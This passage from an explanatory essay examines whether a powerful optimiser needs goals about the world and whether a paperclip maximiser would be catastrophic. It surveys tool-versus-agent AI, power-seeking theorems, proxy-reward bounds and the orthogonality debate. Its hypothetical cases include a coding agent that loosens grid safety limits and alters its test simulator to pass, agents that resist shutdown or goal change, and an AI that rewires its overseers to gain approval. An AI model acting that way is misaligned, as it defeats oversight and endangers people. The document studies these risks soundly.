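This leaves the question of whether a system that behaves as intended in the cases its trainers can check will also do so in the cases they can't. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose to study alignment as this kind of generalisation. They replace the single training objective with a collection of specific requirements, train on some of them and use others to test the result. For the machine with the press, one requirement might be that it leaves the camera alone, and another that it reports a jam. They prove how much independent testing is needed for rigorous evidence that a system is aligned across the requirements in the collection. They leave open how to choose requirements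 that capture what people mean, and when success will carry over to requirements the system has never encountered.

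## Whether a powerful optimiser needs goals about the physical world

In a 2014 online discussion of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a reader complained that Bostrom assumes that an AI has a single utility function and that this function scores states of the universe. The reader described a capable program without such a function. If a program like that can do everything people want from AI, it matters much less whether engineers can give a machine a goal about real paperclips.

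### A program that receives its problem from outside

The program works on one problem at a time. A user gives it a domain, which is a formal description of a situation, the possible actions and their likely results. The user also specifies what to maximise within that domain. The program returns a good action and stops. It might choose a chess move for one user and then a delivery route for another, maximising a different quantity each time.

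Suppose the domain describes the wire press and how often it jams. The program compares an expected nine paperclips from running the press with none from leaving it alone, and returns "run the press". If the real press broke down this morning, that answer is still correct for the description, and the program has no reason to repair the press. It also has no reason to hang a photograph in front of the camera, because the description mentions neither a photograph nor a camera.

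This program is a cross-domain optimiser without a goal about the world. Yudkowsky's account of cross-domain optimisation makes it harder to separate such optimisation from goals about the world. He describes an optimiser as something that steers the future into a small set of outcomes that it ranks highly. In 2008 he proposed measuring its power by the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one it achieves, so one in 1,024 counts as 10 bits. He thinks that steering outcomes across domains is part of what distinguishes human intelligence from narrow AI programs. For example, people once lit their homes with candles, and some now light them with energy from miles underground. The goal is the same, but the new method uses parts of nature that candle makers knew nothing about.

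The measure works for chess moves and proofs as well as for events in the world. But a system steers the future only if its choices affect the world, and the reader's program chooses only within a description. Before it can steer the future, somebody has to give it a description of the real world and carry out its answer.

### Great power in a formal domain

A participant in a 2012 argument about wireheading gave the example of a theorem prover, which searches through possible proofs of a given theorem. Its search doesn't include switching to an easier theorem or giving up and being happy. Similarly, a chess program chooses among legal moves, so it never considers insulting its opponent or hacking the computer that runs the game, and it still beats every human player.

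In October 2026, AI systems showed how much a machine can achieve within a formal domain. They worked on 3-SAT, a logic problem in which the task is to find values that satisfy every condition in a list, if any exist. A typical condition is "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". With n variables there are 2^n combinations to try, or about 1.3 × 10^30 when n is 100. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time that any algorithm needs for 3-SAT must grow exponentially with n. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm without human input. OpenAI's AI also refuted the hypothesis, with a computer-checked proof in the formal language Lean (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, October 2026).

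If a sound checker accepts a proof of the right statement, the statement has been proved, whatever the system that wrote the proof was trying to do. This avoids the problem with the tray, where a photograph of a full tray can hide an empty one. The problem returns once the system can affect things outside mathematics. For example, a system that controlled the computer could replace the checker with one that accepts everything.

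The refutations show that a system can do exceptionally difficult intellectual work on a task that doesn't require the physical world to be in any particular state. The system may still have goals about that world. Claude models are general language models that also work as agents, and their training may have given them tendencies that a proof doesn't reveal.

### A will that adds nothing to engineering

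Another participant in the 2012 argument made the stronger claim that a will "to really live and really do stuff" is very hard to build into a machine and adds nothing to its engineering powers. On this view, an AI with such a will would not out-engineer everyone else.

The participant also said they would change their mind and become concerned if very powerful engineering tools kept wireheading, to the point that people couldn't get much use out of them. They would then be badly frightened that somebody might fix the problem, and that this might lead to something undesirable that would be impossible to deal with.

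The tools of 2026 are powerful. They sometimes cheat at their tasks, but people get a great deal of use out of them, so the condition as stated has not been met. This is only mildly reassuring, because the participant imagined that engineers would build powerful tools before finding out how to make them do real work. If the same training makes a system both capable and inclined to finish its tasks, there will never be a period in which powerful but useless tools serve as a warning.

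The two parts of the claim also need separate evidence. The theory of AIXI and the delusion box supports the first part, since a reward maximiser has no goal about the world and nobody has a general method for giving it one. But the theory doesn't show whether a powerful optimiser needs such a goal. A program could design a better wire press without having any goal about whether it gets built, which supports the participant's view. However, engineers also build prototypes, see how they fail and decide what to try next, and a program that can do those things may well design better presses than one that can't.

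### Tools and services

Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) turned a similar idea into a proposal for how to build AI. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was criticising the organisation now called MIRI. He argued, among other things, that it neglected the difference between a tool and an agent, an objection that a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

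His example of a tool is Google Maps. It considers several routes, scores each one by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who doesn't like the route can change the settings and get another. A tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. The agent then carries out the action, whereas the tool displays it to the user along with its likely consequences and some alternatives. A tool in charge of the wire press would print "run the press" and wait. In his view, it would have no reason to deceive anyone, because its instructions don't include making the quantity as high as possible.

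Karnofsky expected several objections. If the tool needs more data, he wrote, it can recommend collecting more. If programmers want it to improve its own code, they can run a fixed number of rounds of improvement and end up with a better tool. He also considered that somebody might release an agent to win a race for power. He argued that such a person would already be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and so would be unlikely to use a theory of safe agents even if MIRI produced one. He thought security measures were the right response to that danger.

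His proposal works best for software that lists its options and scores them. He thought intelligence probably always involves those steps, though he was not highly confident. A neural network trained to act can produce its next action directly, without a list of alternatives for anyone to inspect. Its owners can still require it to ask permission before acting, but they may have to approve a proposal without knowing why the network made it.

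Drexler's 2019 report on AI services argues that general ability doesn't have to take the form of one agent with one goal. A service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a component, with limited time and resources. Services can also develop new services, so AI could speed up AI research without any single system that rewrites itself. A service can know a lot about the world without trying to change it. For example, a good translation service has to know what paperclips are, but its task is finished when it delivers the text. Drexler accepts that agents are possible, and he counts building them among the services that people could ask for.

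### When the domain is the real world

The reader who described the program in 2014 also said it would still be dangerous, because anyone could ask it to optimise a function over the universe. In another online discussion, a participant explained how this might work in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Patterns of these cells can act as computers.

In the participant's example, one such computer runs a program that contains an exact description of the whole grid, including the computer itself. The program looks for a number N for which it can prove that outputting N would lead to many paperclips. When it finds one, it writes N to a register and halts. The register is connected to machinery that fills the grid with paperclips. The program has no sensors and receives no reward.

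A critic objected that this program would wirehead too. It could choose an output that launched a glider, a small pattern that moves across the grid, into its own memory and changed its definition of the goal. The participant replied that the goal is an equation, and changing the computer's copy of it doesn't make N a solution to the original, so the program would reject that N and try the next one. This is a good answer, and it shows that a search through a formal domain can have enormous effects on a world if the domain describes that world accurately.

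The critic's better objection was that no AI in our universe could have such a description, because it would occupy a tiny part of the universe and would have to learn about the rest. The participant acknowledged that the program took no input from its surroundings, and that nobody understood exactly how an AI should sense things and modify itself. The reader in the 2014 discussion similarly cautioned that people know how to solve many well-specified problems given enough computing power, but not how to optimise a function over states of the universe without first settling how to model it. The ontological crises that de Blanc described are part of the same difficulty.

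But a user can do harm without a model of the whole universe. The critic agreed that a narrow program with no will to affect anything could search a simulation for a dangerous virus and pass the result to an automated laboratory. So the program's lack of goals offers little protection against a person who has a harmful goal and a good enough model. However, a person would have to start this catastrophe, whereas the paperclip maximiser is supposed to be dangerous even if nobody wants the result.

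### Plans that people read

A tool might also cause harm that nobody wants. One reader of Karnofsky's proposal asked what the tool's prediction function predicts. It might predict what will happen if people carry out an action, or what will happen if the program displays that action on a screen.

Suppose a bank has a 10 per cent chance of failing this week, but a 95 per cent chance if a trusted program predicts failure, because customers would then withdraw their money. A program that ignores the effects of its own forecast will predict that the bank will survive, with a 90 per cent chance of being right. A program that chooses the forecast most likely to come true once people have read it will predict failure. Although this second program only prints an answer, it makes the bank much more likely to fail. Its designers could make it ignore the effects of its forecasts, but it would then give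 poor advice whenever those effects mattered.

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), Yudkowsky argues that a planning tool would need most of the same parts as an agent. It has to work out what the user wants, model the world, find a plan and explain it, and he thinks each part is hard to build safely. The explanation is a particular problem because the reasoning behind a strong planner's choice may be too long for anyone to follow. If a chess computer recommends a move, the full reason may be a tree of billions of possible sequences of moves. If a tool predicts that a DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, people may have to trust the prediction without being able to check the reasoning.

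Requiring plans that people can understand brings back the problem of the forecast. Yudkowsky repeats a reader's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool answers that the patient is certain to die soon. The patient gives up and dies, and the disease is gone at no cost, which is a success by a badly chosen measure. If the tool instead selects plans by how good the result will be, it may tell the user something false because believing it leads to a good result.

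These examples are a serious problem for the claim that displaying a plan is harmless in itself, but they depend on the program choosing what to display by its effect on the reader. Google Maps scores the route and then draws it, and nothing in the design Karnofsky describes makes it choose a drawing that will influence the driver. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for a tool whose designers also optimise its explanations, which they would probably want to do if its plans were hard to follow.

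A tool can need a model of the world without having goals about the world, as the translator example shows. But a good model makes it easier to turn a tool into an agent, because a program that can already work out which action to take only needs something to carry it out.

### Why people add action

Yudkowsky pointed out that a lot of software already acts without waiting for a person to approve each action. For example, a computer reallocates its memory and a car adjusts its fuel mix. People notice the programs that make suggestions because those are the ones they interact with.

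*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, makes the economic case for agents. One reason is speed. Suppose a trading decision takes two seconds, one for the program to calculate and one for a person to approve. If the program becomes 100 times faster, the decision still takes 1.01 seconds. Removing the person cuts that to 0.01 seconds, which is 101 times faster. The owner therefore gains more from removing the person as the program improves.

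People may also make the results worse. In advanced chess, players work with computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, they mostly chose between the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as simple as clicking on the wrong square. A person who approves every suggestion without being able to judge it adds delay and may add errors.

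By late 2026, companies were selling agents to the public. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (Fortune, December 2026) reported that OpenAI had opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December, after launching them for higher-paying customers in September. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through accounts the user connects. They compete with Meta's agent, Muse. *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, October 2026) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half.

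These products are good evidence that companies will add real-world action when customers want it, even if the underlying model could have remained a tool. They are much weaker evidence for the paperclip maximiser, because a machine can have tasks about the world without having a goal that it pursues without limit. An agent asked to buy a train ticket has to get a real ticket, but it can stop once it has one.

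Demand for agents also doesn't make every dangerous design inevitable. One reader of Karnofsky's proposal predicted that people would eventually build any kind of agent they could. Another replied that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has built a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to spread long-lasting fallout, but added that the comparison is imperfect. Bombs need huge facilities and political support, while an agent might need only the right information and a powerful enough computer. Branwen allows that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

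### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

Branwen also argues against the claim that a will to act adds nothing to engineering power. He thinks agents will learn better than tools because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose the wire press has 1,024 numbered settings and jams at every setting above some unknown point. A learner that chooses each test after seeing the last result can halve the range every time and find the point in about ten tests. A learner that must choose all its tests in advance may need about a thousand to be sure of finding it.

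He also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can act as a tool by choosing only to communicate, so it has all of a tool's options and more. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and that it looks far enough ahead to benefit from exploration.

This shows that the 2012 participant was wrong if "doing stuff" includes running experiments. But many of the actions on Branwen's list happen inside the computer, such as deciding which part of an image to examine or how long to keep calculating. They give a program more control over its own thinking without giving it a preference about anything in the physical world. Even the learner at the press needs only the goal of answering a question about the press correctly, which gives it a reason to run ten tests but not to fill the tray.

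*GPT-X, Paperclip Maximizer?*, an essay from the time of the language model GPT-3, argues that a fixed goal can even get in the way of learning. It contrasts systems trained to achieve a single goal with systems trained to model their surroundings. AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, could improve by aiming only to win because every stone on the board affects the result. A system in the natural world would learn much less from the goal of making paperclips. Dogs, for instance, have almost nothing to do with paperclips, so a learner rewarded only for paperclips would have little reason to form the concept of a dog. GPT-3 learned about dogs because its task was to predict text on every subject.

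The author concluded, with low confidence, that nobody might be able to set a final goal for a generally intelligent system. Developers might only be able to apply "pressures", much as hunger influences people without fully determining what they do. Later practice partly supports this. Language models learned most of their broad knowledge from prediction, and developers then trained them further to follow instructions and complete tasks. That further training could instil goals as well as habits, so a system that first learned about the world without having goals about it may later acquire them.

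A system trained only to predict can also behave like an agent. Branwen had thought the idea that a tool might contain a dangerous planner was mostly theoretical, until he saw how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after being trained only to predict text. An imitation of an agent in a story is harmless while it remains text. Once the same text is used to send emails or make payments, it matters less whether the system has the goal it is imitating.

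### What coherent choice implies

A more abstract argument is that any competent agent will end up with a utility function, whatever its builders intended. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny for each swap to something it prefers. After three swaps it has what it started with and is three pence poorer, so a trader who repeated this 1,000 times would take £30 from it. A capable agent should avoid losing money like this. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's choices between gambles satisfy certain consistency conditions, it acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

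The theorem does not imply that a useful AI will want to take over the world, because it doesn't determine what the utility function is about. In the 2014 discussion, one participant suggested that you could work out a utility function from what a system does. The reader who had described the program replied with the example of cat, a Unix program that copies its input to its output. You could say that cat gets a utility of 1 if it outputs what its code specifies and 0 otherwise. This function describes cat perfectly, but it is about the memory of an abstract machine, and cat would gain no utility by escaping from its computer to find more processing power.

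Rohin Shah, who co-wrote *Goal Misgeneralization*, has made the general point that any behaviour maximises some utility function over complete histories. You can always write a function that gives 1 to histories in which the system behaves that way and 0 to the rest. A robot that only twitches, for example, is a perfect maximiser of a function that rewards twitching. We therefore can't use the theorem to predict whether a system will gather resources or resist being switched off.

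Shah thinks it is more useful to ask how a system will behave in new situations. Suppose two programs play noughts and crosses perfectly, one by working out the consequences of each move and the other by looking up every position in a table of correct moves. Nobody could tell them apart by watching ordinary games. But if the rules were reversed, so that the player who gets three in a row loses, the program that calculates would still play perfectly, while the one with the table would lose to any competent player. We can therefore predict how the first program will behave under the new rules by assuming that it wants to win, but we can't predict the second that way.

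A later online essay describes a useful trading program whose utility depends on its actions as well as its profits. The example answers the objection that a twitching robot is useless and that useful systems will have goals about the world. The program's designers start with an imaginary trader that only maximises profit. When that trader would act legally, the program gets a utility of 1 for copying it. When the trader would break the law, the program gets 1 for making no trade and 0 for anything else. This is a legitimate utility function, and the program that maximises it does useful work and has no circular preferences. It sometimes passes up a profit because profits from illegal trades add nothing to its utility.

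According to the essay, people who worry about paperclip maximisers may not be relying on the theorem. They may instead expect agents that care only about results to be easier to train and to outcompete other agents, or to emerge once AIs do most of the research on new AIs. These are claims about engineering and economics, which evidence could support or undermine. The claim about training has some merit, because results are often easier to judge than conduct. A trading firm can calculate its profit at the end of the day, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal.

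One way to train the more restrained program would be to train an unrestrained one first, then train another to imitate it except where it breaks the rules. The essay roughly estimates that this would double the cost, since it takes two training runs. It also wouldn't help if the first program could cause a catastrophe before anyone could copy it. A method called MONA avoids the need to train an unrestrained program first. It rewards an agent for the immediate result of each action and for an overseer's approval of that action, but not for later results, so the agent has less to gain from a long plan to tamper with its reward. The overseer still has to recognise bad actions.

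Competition could also favour restrained agents, at least while they are about as capable as people. A company that gives an AI access to its bank account has good reason to prefer one that stays within its instructions. The essay's author is less sure what would happen with much more capable systems, or in a race where caution means falling behind. The author also doesn't know how anyone could tell whether such a system valued its restrictions for their own sake or would discard them once it could.

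## Whether a working paperclip maximiser would be catastrophic

The sceptics doubt that anyone could build a machine with a goal about actual paperclips and a good model of the world. If somebody did, whether it caused a catastrophe would depend on how it treated things it didn't care about, including people and the land they live on.

### Taking from places it doesn't care about

The physicist Frank Tipler has argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) examine this idea with a simple model that divides the universe into regions. At each step, an agent chooses an action for every region. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. The agent adds up the utility it gets from each region's final state and picks the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent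 to a region if every possible state of that region gives it the same utility.

The model's central idea is a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in one region that returns all the resources it uses and leaves some over. Making solar panels is an example, because they eventually return more energy than it took to make them. Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, but the resources it gains this way there would let it do better elsewhere than it ever could without them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every best plan then takes resources from the region. A plan that takes nothing from it can't beat the best result possible without its resources, and the agent has a plan that does.

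They illustrate this with a universe made of cells. Each cell contains a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for a used-up cell. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which turns the cell into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also use one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. Suppose a workshop has four cells, all 0, and the agent gets a utility of 1 for every 1 there. A village next door has the cells 1, 0, 1, 1, which is how the villagers like them. If the agent leaves the village alone, it has to burn two workshop cells to change the other two, and gets a utility of 2. If it burns the village's four cells, it can change all four in the workshop and gets 4.

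A little concern for the village would not protect it. In this example the village's energy is worth 2 to the agent, so the agent will still take some of it if the agent's utility differs by less than 2 between the best and worst states of the village. An agent that cares a lot about the village can also be dangerous. If it likes 1s there too, it will turn some of the village's cells into 1s and burn nearly all the rest, whatever the villagers wanted.

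The far greater energy elsewhere, such as in the asteroid belt, is therefore no reason to think the agent would spare the earth, because it could take both. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that anyone who expects it to spare the earth has to show that stripping the earth would use more resources than it yields. Each square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day. They accept that the agent would trade with people, but only for as long as trade brought it more than force would.

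They describe the mathematics as easy and expect some readers to find the theorems trivial. The results depend mostly on four assumptions: the agent knows what every action will do, no rival stands in its way, extra resources are never a burden, and only the final state counts, so it can take as long as it likes. A literal paperclip maximiser fits the last two well, since almost any matter or energy would help it and it is patient. Whether the first two hold depends on how far it outclasses everyone else.

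### How many goals favour power

Making paperclips is only one possible goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and colleagues asked what agents would do under many different goals. They used Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves between states and receives a reward that depends on the state. They proved that when the environment has certain symmetries, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions.

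For example, a machine might be able to either shut down or carry on and settle in one of three rooms, with a reward that depends only on where it ends up. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the three rooms and the shut-down state. Shutting down is best in 6 of them, and carrying on is best in the other 18. Turner and colleagues measure an agent's power in a state by how well it could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a machine that has shut down gets 0.5 on average, while one that can still choose among the three rooms can get 0.75.

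*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result beyond perfect agents to a wide range of decision-makers that somebody could redirect towards other outcomes by changing their settings, including any that choose purely by the expected utility of outcomes. But Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), makes no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by AI might become plausible. "Most reward functions" also refers to a count of possible goals, and engineers don't choose goals at random.

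In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also assumes random goals but reaches a very different conclusion. His imaginary superintelligence, Sia, can have desires about the whole course of events, including her own choices along the way. For instance, if she wants to calculate the digits of π, she may prefer not to stop to repurpose humanity's atoms. Gallow assumes that the expected strength of her desire is the same for every possible course of events, that the actual strength is as likely to be above this expectation as below it, and that her desire for one course of events is independent of her desire for another. He proves that, given any two options, she is then equally likely to prefer either. With three options, each has at least a 25 per cent chance of being her choice.

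He does find three biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, options that keep her desires as they are, and options that lead to more choices later. Suppose she can either keep her desires and later choose between prizes A and B, or change them so that she will choose A. She will keep them if her favourite outcome is "keep and get A" or "keep and get B" rather than "change and get A". If each of the three is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times out of three.

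An agent biased towards having more choices may still risk its survival. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one in six chance of killing her but offers her the same choice again if she survives. Most possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so random desires make her more likely to play. He concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is "mostly false", though it contains some truth. He also points out that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he doesn't try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Nate Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that existing accounts do not support the frightening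 version of the thesis.

Both sets of theorems can be true, because Turner's agents care about the states they reach and Sia may care about anything. We learn little from either about a paperclip maximiser, because we already know its goal. It has no preferences about how the paperclips come about, so it would be willing to pause production if that led to more paperclips in the end. Gallow's criticism is more damaging to the claim that almost any superintelligence would be dangerous. To assess that claim, we need to know which goals AI systems acquire, and he says finding out will take careful empirical work.

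### How much a safe goal has to contain

Nobody intends to build a paperclip maximiser, so it matters whether a more sensible goal would be safer. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to calculate how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent. They represent the designer's preferences as a true reward, a number between −1 and 1 for every possible outcome. These preferences are too complicated to write down, so the agent receives a proxy reward that only approximates them. The designer might write the proxy in code or derive it from people's choices between pairs of outcomes. The agent learns how its environment works and adopts the policy, or plan of behaviour, with the highest expected proxy reward. Marklund and colleagues call such an objective consequentialist because it scores outcomes rather than the actions that led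 to them.

They measure how much the proxy reveals about the true reward as the mutual information between the two, in bits. A 1,000-bit message from the designer to the agent can carry at most 1,000 bits of information about the designer's preferences. A person who chooses between pairs of outcomes picked by somebody else supplies at most one bit per choice.

To say what counts as a catastrophe, they use two baselines:

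- The contemporary value is the best expected true reward from a policy that contains no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless.
- The primordial value is the best expected true reward from an agent that knows the environment and maximises a reward function containing no information about either. A superintelligent robot of this kind would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary formula.

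Marklund and colleagues consider situations where the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is well above it. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a chosen threshold between the two. A count of paperclips contains almost no information about what people value, so a paperclip maximiser would produce a result close to the primordial value.

Their main theorem gives the least information that the proxy must contain if the agent is to reach the threshold:

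I ≥ (1/p) × D(t ‖ b)

Here I is the mutual information, t is the safety threshold, and b is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward at that baseline. The attainability, p, is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might be in. The formula uses the outcome for which this chance is highest. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which de Blanc used to compare predictions:

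D(t ‖ b) = t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))

If t is 0.5 and b is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy must therefore contain at least 4 million bits about the designer's preferences.

The simplest case in Marklund and colleagues' paper shows where the multiplication comes from. Every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and the designer doesn't know which ones the agent will be able to reach. The outcomes are sorted at random into, say, a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The agent will choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. The designer therefore has to make the top outcome safe in enough of the groups, because any of them might be the attainable one. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, it takes about ten bits per group to pick a safe one with certainty and about four to pick one half the time. Even at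 four bits per group, a million groups require about 4 million bits.

Their practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy rewards it for few outages and for code that passes simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because the system shuts itself down when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It also changes the simulator so that its code keeps passing the tests. These changes make a serious blackout more likely. The designers could fix this proxy once they saw the problem, but they couldn't list every such problem in advance. An incompetent agent would be much less dangerous, because nobody would accept its code.

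### What the theorem takes for granted

Marklund and colleagues assume that the primordial value is low and then work out how much information it takes to do better. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a capable agent with an arbitrary goal would ruin the world. Anyone who doubts that a paperclip maximiser would be dangerous can reject the assumption, and persuading them would take a separate argument, such as the one about the workshop and the village.

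The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so the agent can't infer anything about one outcome from learning that another is good. Real preferences are related, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most others. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups, all outcomes in a group have the same reward, and the agent can generalise perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. They argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. But they leave other kinds of generalisation to future work, and a system that can learn from a few examples that people dislike dying needs far fewer bits than their formula gives. The theorem further assumes that knowing what the agent could achieve provides no information about which outcomes are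 good.

The bound depends on numbers that nobody has measured. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. However, the formula uses the number of bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the number needed to describe one fully. In the example where one outcome in 1,000 is safe, it takes ten bits. The 4 million bits in that example would fit into half a megabyte, although collecting them one choice at a time would take a lot of work. The requirement is impossible to meet only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare or any particular outcome is extraordinarily hard to reach.

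The agent in the theorem also knows its environment and finds the very best policy for it. One that knew less might never discover that loosening the safety limits raises its reward. Marklund and colleagues turn this into a positive result, which they call Goldilocks' law. They consider an agent that balances the proxy against a penalty for straying from harmless behaviour, and so maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward) − D(P ‖ P₀)

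where P gives the probability of each policy it might follow, P₀ is an even mixture of the best uninformed policies, and λ is the optimisation pressure. Suppose that there are two such policies, with proxy rewards of 1 and 0. With D in natural units, the agent picks the higher-scoring one 73 per cent of the time if λ is 1, and almost always if λ is 10. They prove that however few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy within that budget and some λ for which the agent does better than the contemporary value. The only condition is that some of the best uninformed policies may turn out better than others.

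This proves that a suitable proxy and λ exist, but not that a designer can find them or that the improvement will be large. Developers already use rough versions of the method when they keep a language model close to an earlier version during reinforcement learning, or stop training early. The method limits what the agent can do. That may be acceptable in a factory, since an AI that makes paperclips slightly better than the staff do is useful and doesn't need to understand much about the rest of the world.

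The last major assumption is that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues expect that an agent could do better if it kept learning what people want, by receiving feedback on its behaviour, asking about outcomes it was unsure of and observing the world. They don't prove that this would prevent a catastrophe. The theorem also doesn't directly cover the many systems whose settings developers leave unchanged after training. Such a system may have no explicit objective when people use it, though some researchers worry that it might behave as if it had one.

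### Whether it would question its goal

The theorem would also not apply to an agent that changed its own objective. Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that a truly intelligent agent might well do so. In their view, the usual case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control is about general intelligence, which is like ours but greater. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a machine with general intelligence should be able to as well.

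Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A program that only plays Go is like the soldier and threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it would have to look beyond the board and realise, for example, that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine capable of that thought couldn't also think that some things matter more than winning at Go. They still accept that a powerful machine with only instrumental intelligence could do a lot of damage if people designed or used it badly.

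The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligence could think about its goals. But he argues, as Bostrom did in 2003, that it would judge any new goal by its current one, so a paperclip maximiser would usually keep its goal. It could understand that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments but have no reason to act on that.

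Häggström gives an exception in which a stronger AI captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor can find. If it obeys, the captor will make and look after a heap of 10^17 paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The maximiser expects more paperclips if it obeys, so it changes its goal.

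Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute the general claim that rational agents protect their goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), they argue that an agent that gives up a goal doesn't fail to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. If they are right, rationality doesn't require agents to protect their goals. But the machine in the thought experiment would still normally refuse to change its goal, because it scores that action, like every other, by the number of paperclips it expects the action to lead to.

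Häggström admits that his argument is partly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of this kind. That assumption would be false if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that anyone who knows them will act on them. He doubts that all three are, but doesn't rule it out. Even then people might not be safe. If the true morality were to maximise pleasure, for instance, a superintelligence might replace us with matter arranged to feel more of it.

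Müller and Cannon's objection is stronger against a prediction about real AI than against the thought experiment. A system with several vague and conflicting aims might change them considerably when it reflected on them, as people do. The new aims could be better or worse than the original ones.

### Whether it would see the mistake

A more modest hope is that the machine would notice its makers' mistake. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Richard Loosemore discusses an AI that is told to maximise human happiness and decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip, even though its makers protest that they didn't mean this. Loosemore thinks the AI could go ahead only if it treated its own conclusions as infallible. He argues that a superintelligence would know that its knowledge is incomplete, its concepts are imprecise and its designers make errors. If it ignored overwhelming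 evidence of a mistake here, it would probably have ignored such evidence many times before, and could hardly have become so intelligent.

A reader replies, in the discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, that the AI need not think itself infallible. It would listen to the protests, understand them and correctly conclude that its makers regretted the goal, but it would carry on because nobody had given it the goal of doing what they meant. Doubting its own reasoning gives a paperclip maximiser good reason to check whether a factory plan will work, but no reason to want fewer paperclips.

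Loosemore's practical suggestion is harder to dismiss. He says developers routinely put sanity checks into their systems and could make the AI consult its programmers before it acts. Yudkowsky has objected that an AI whose goal is to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approved of everything. Loosemore replies that it would have to ask them first. This is a good reply if consultation is a rule that applies to every action, but it fails if approval is one more quantity for the AI to maximise, because rewiring the programmers is then a way to get more of it.

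The reply that a machine could know what we mean without caring also assumes that somebody wrote its goal into it separately from its knowledge. Developers now train language models to follow instructions as people mean them, so these models have at least some tendency to act on what they know about our intentions. A machine that reliably acted on our intentions would not be a paperclip maximiser, even if its instructions mentioned only paperclips.

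### Whether power would be worth the price

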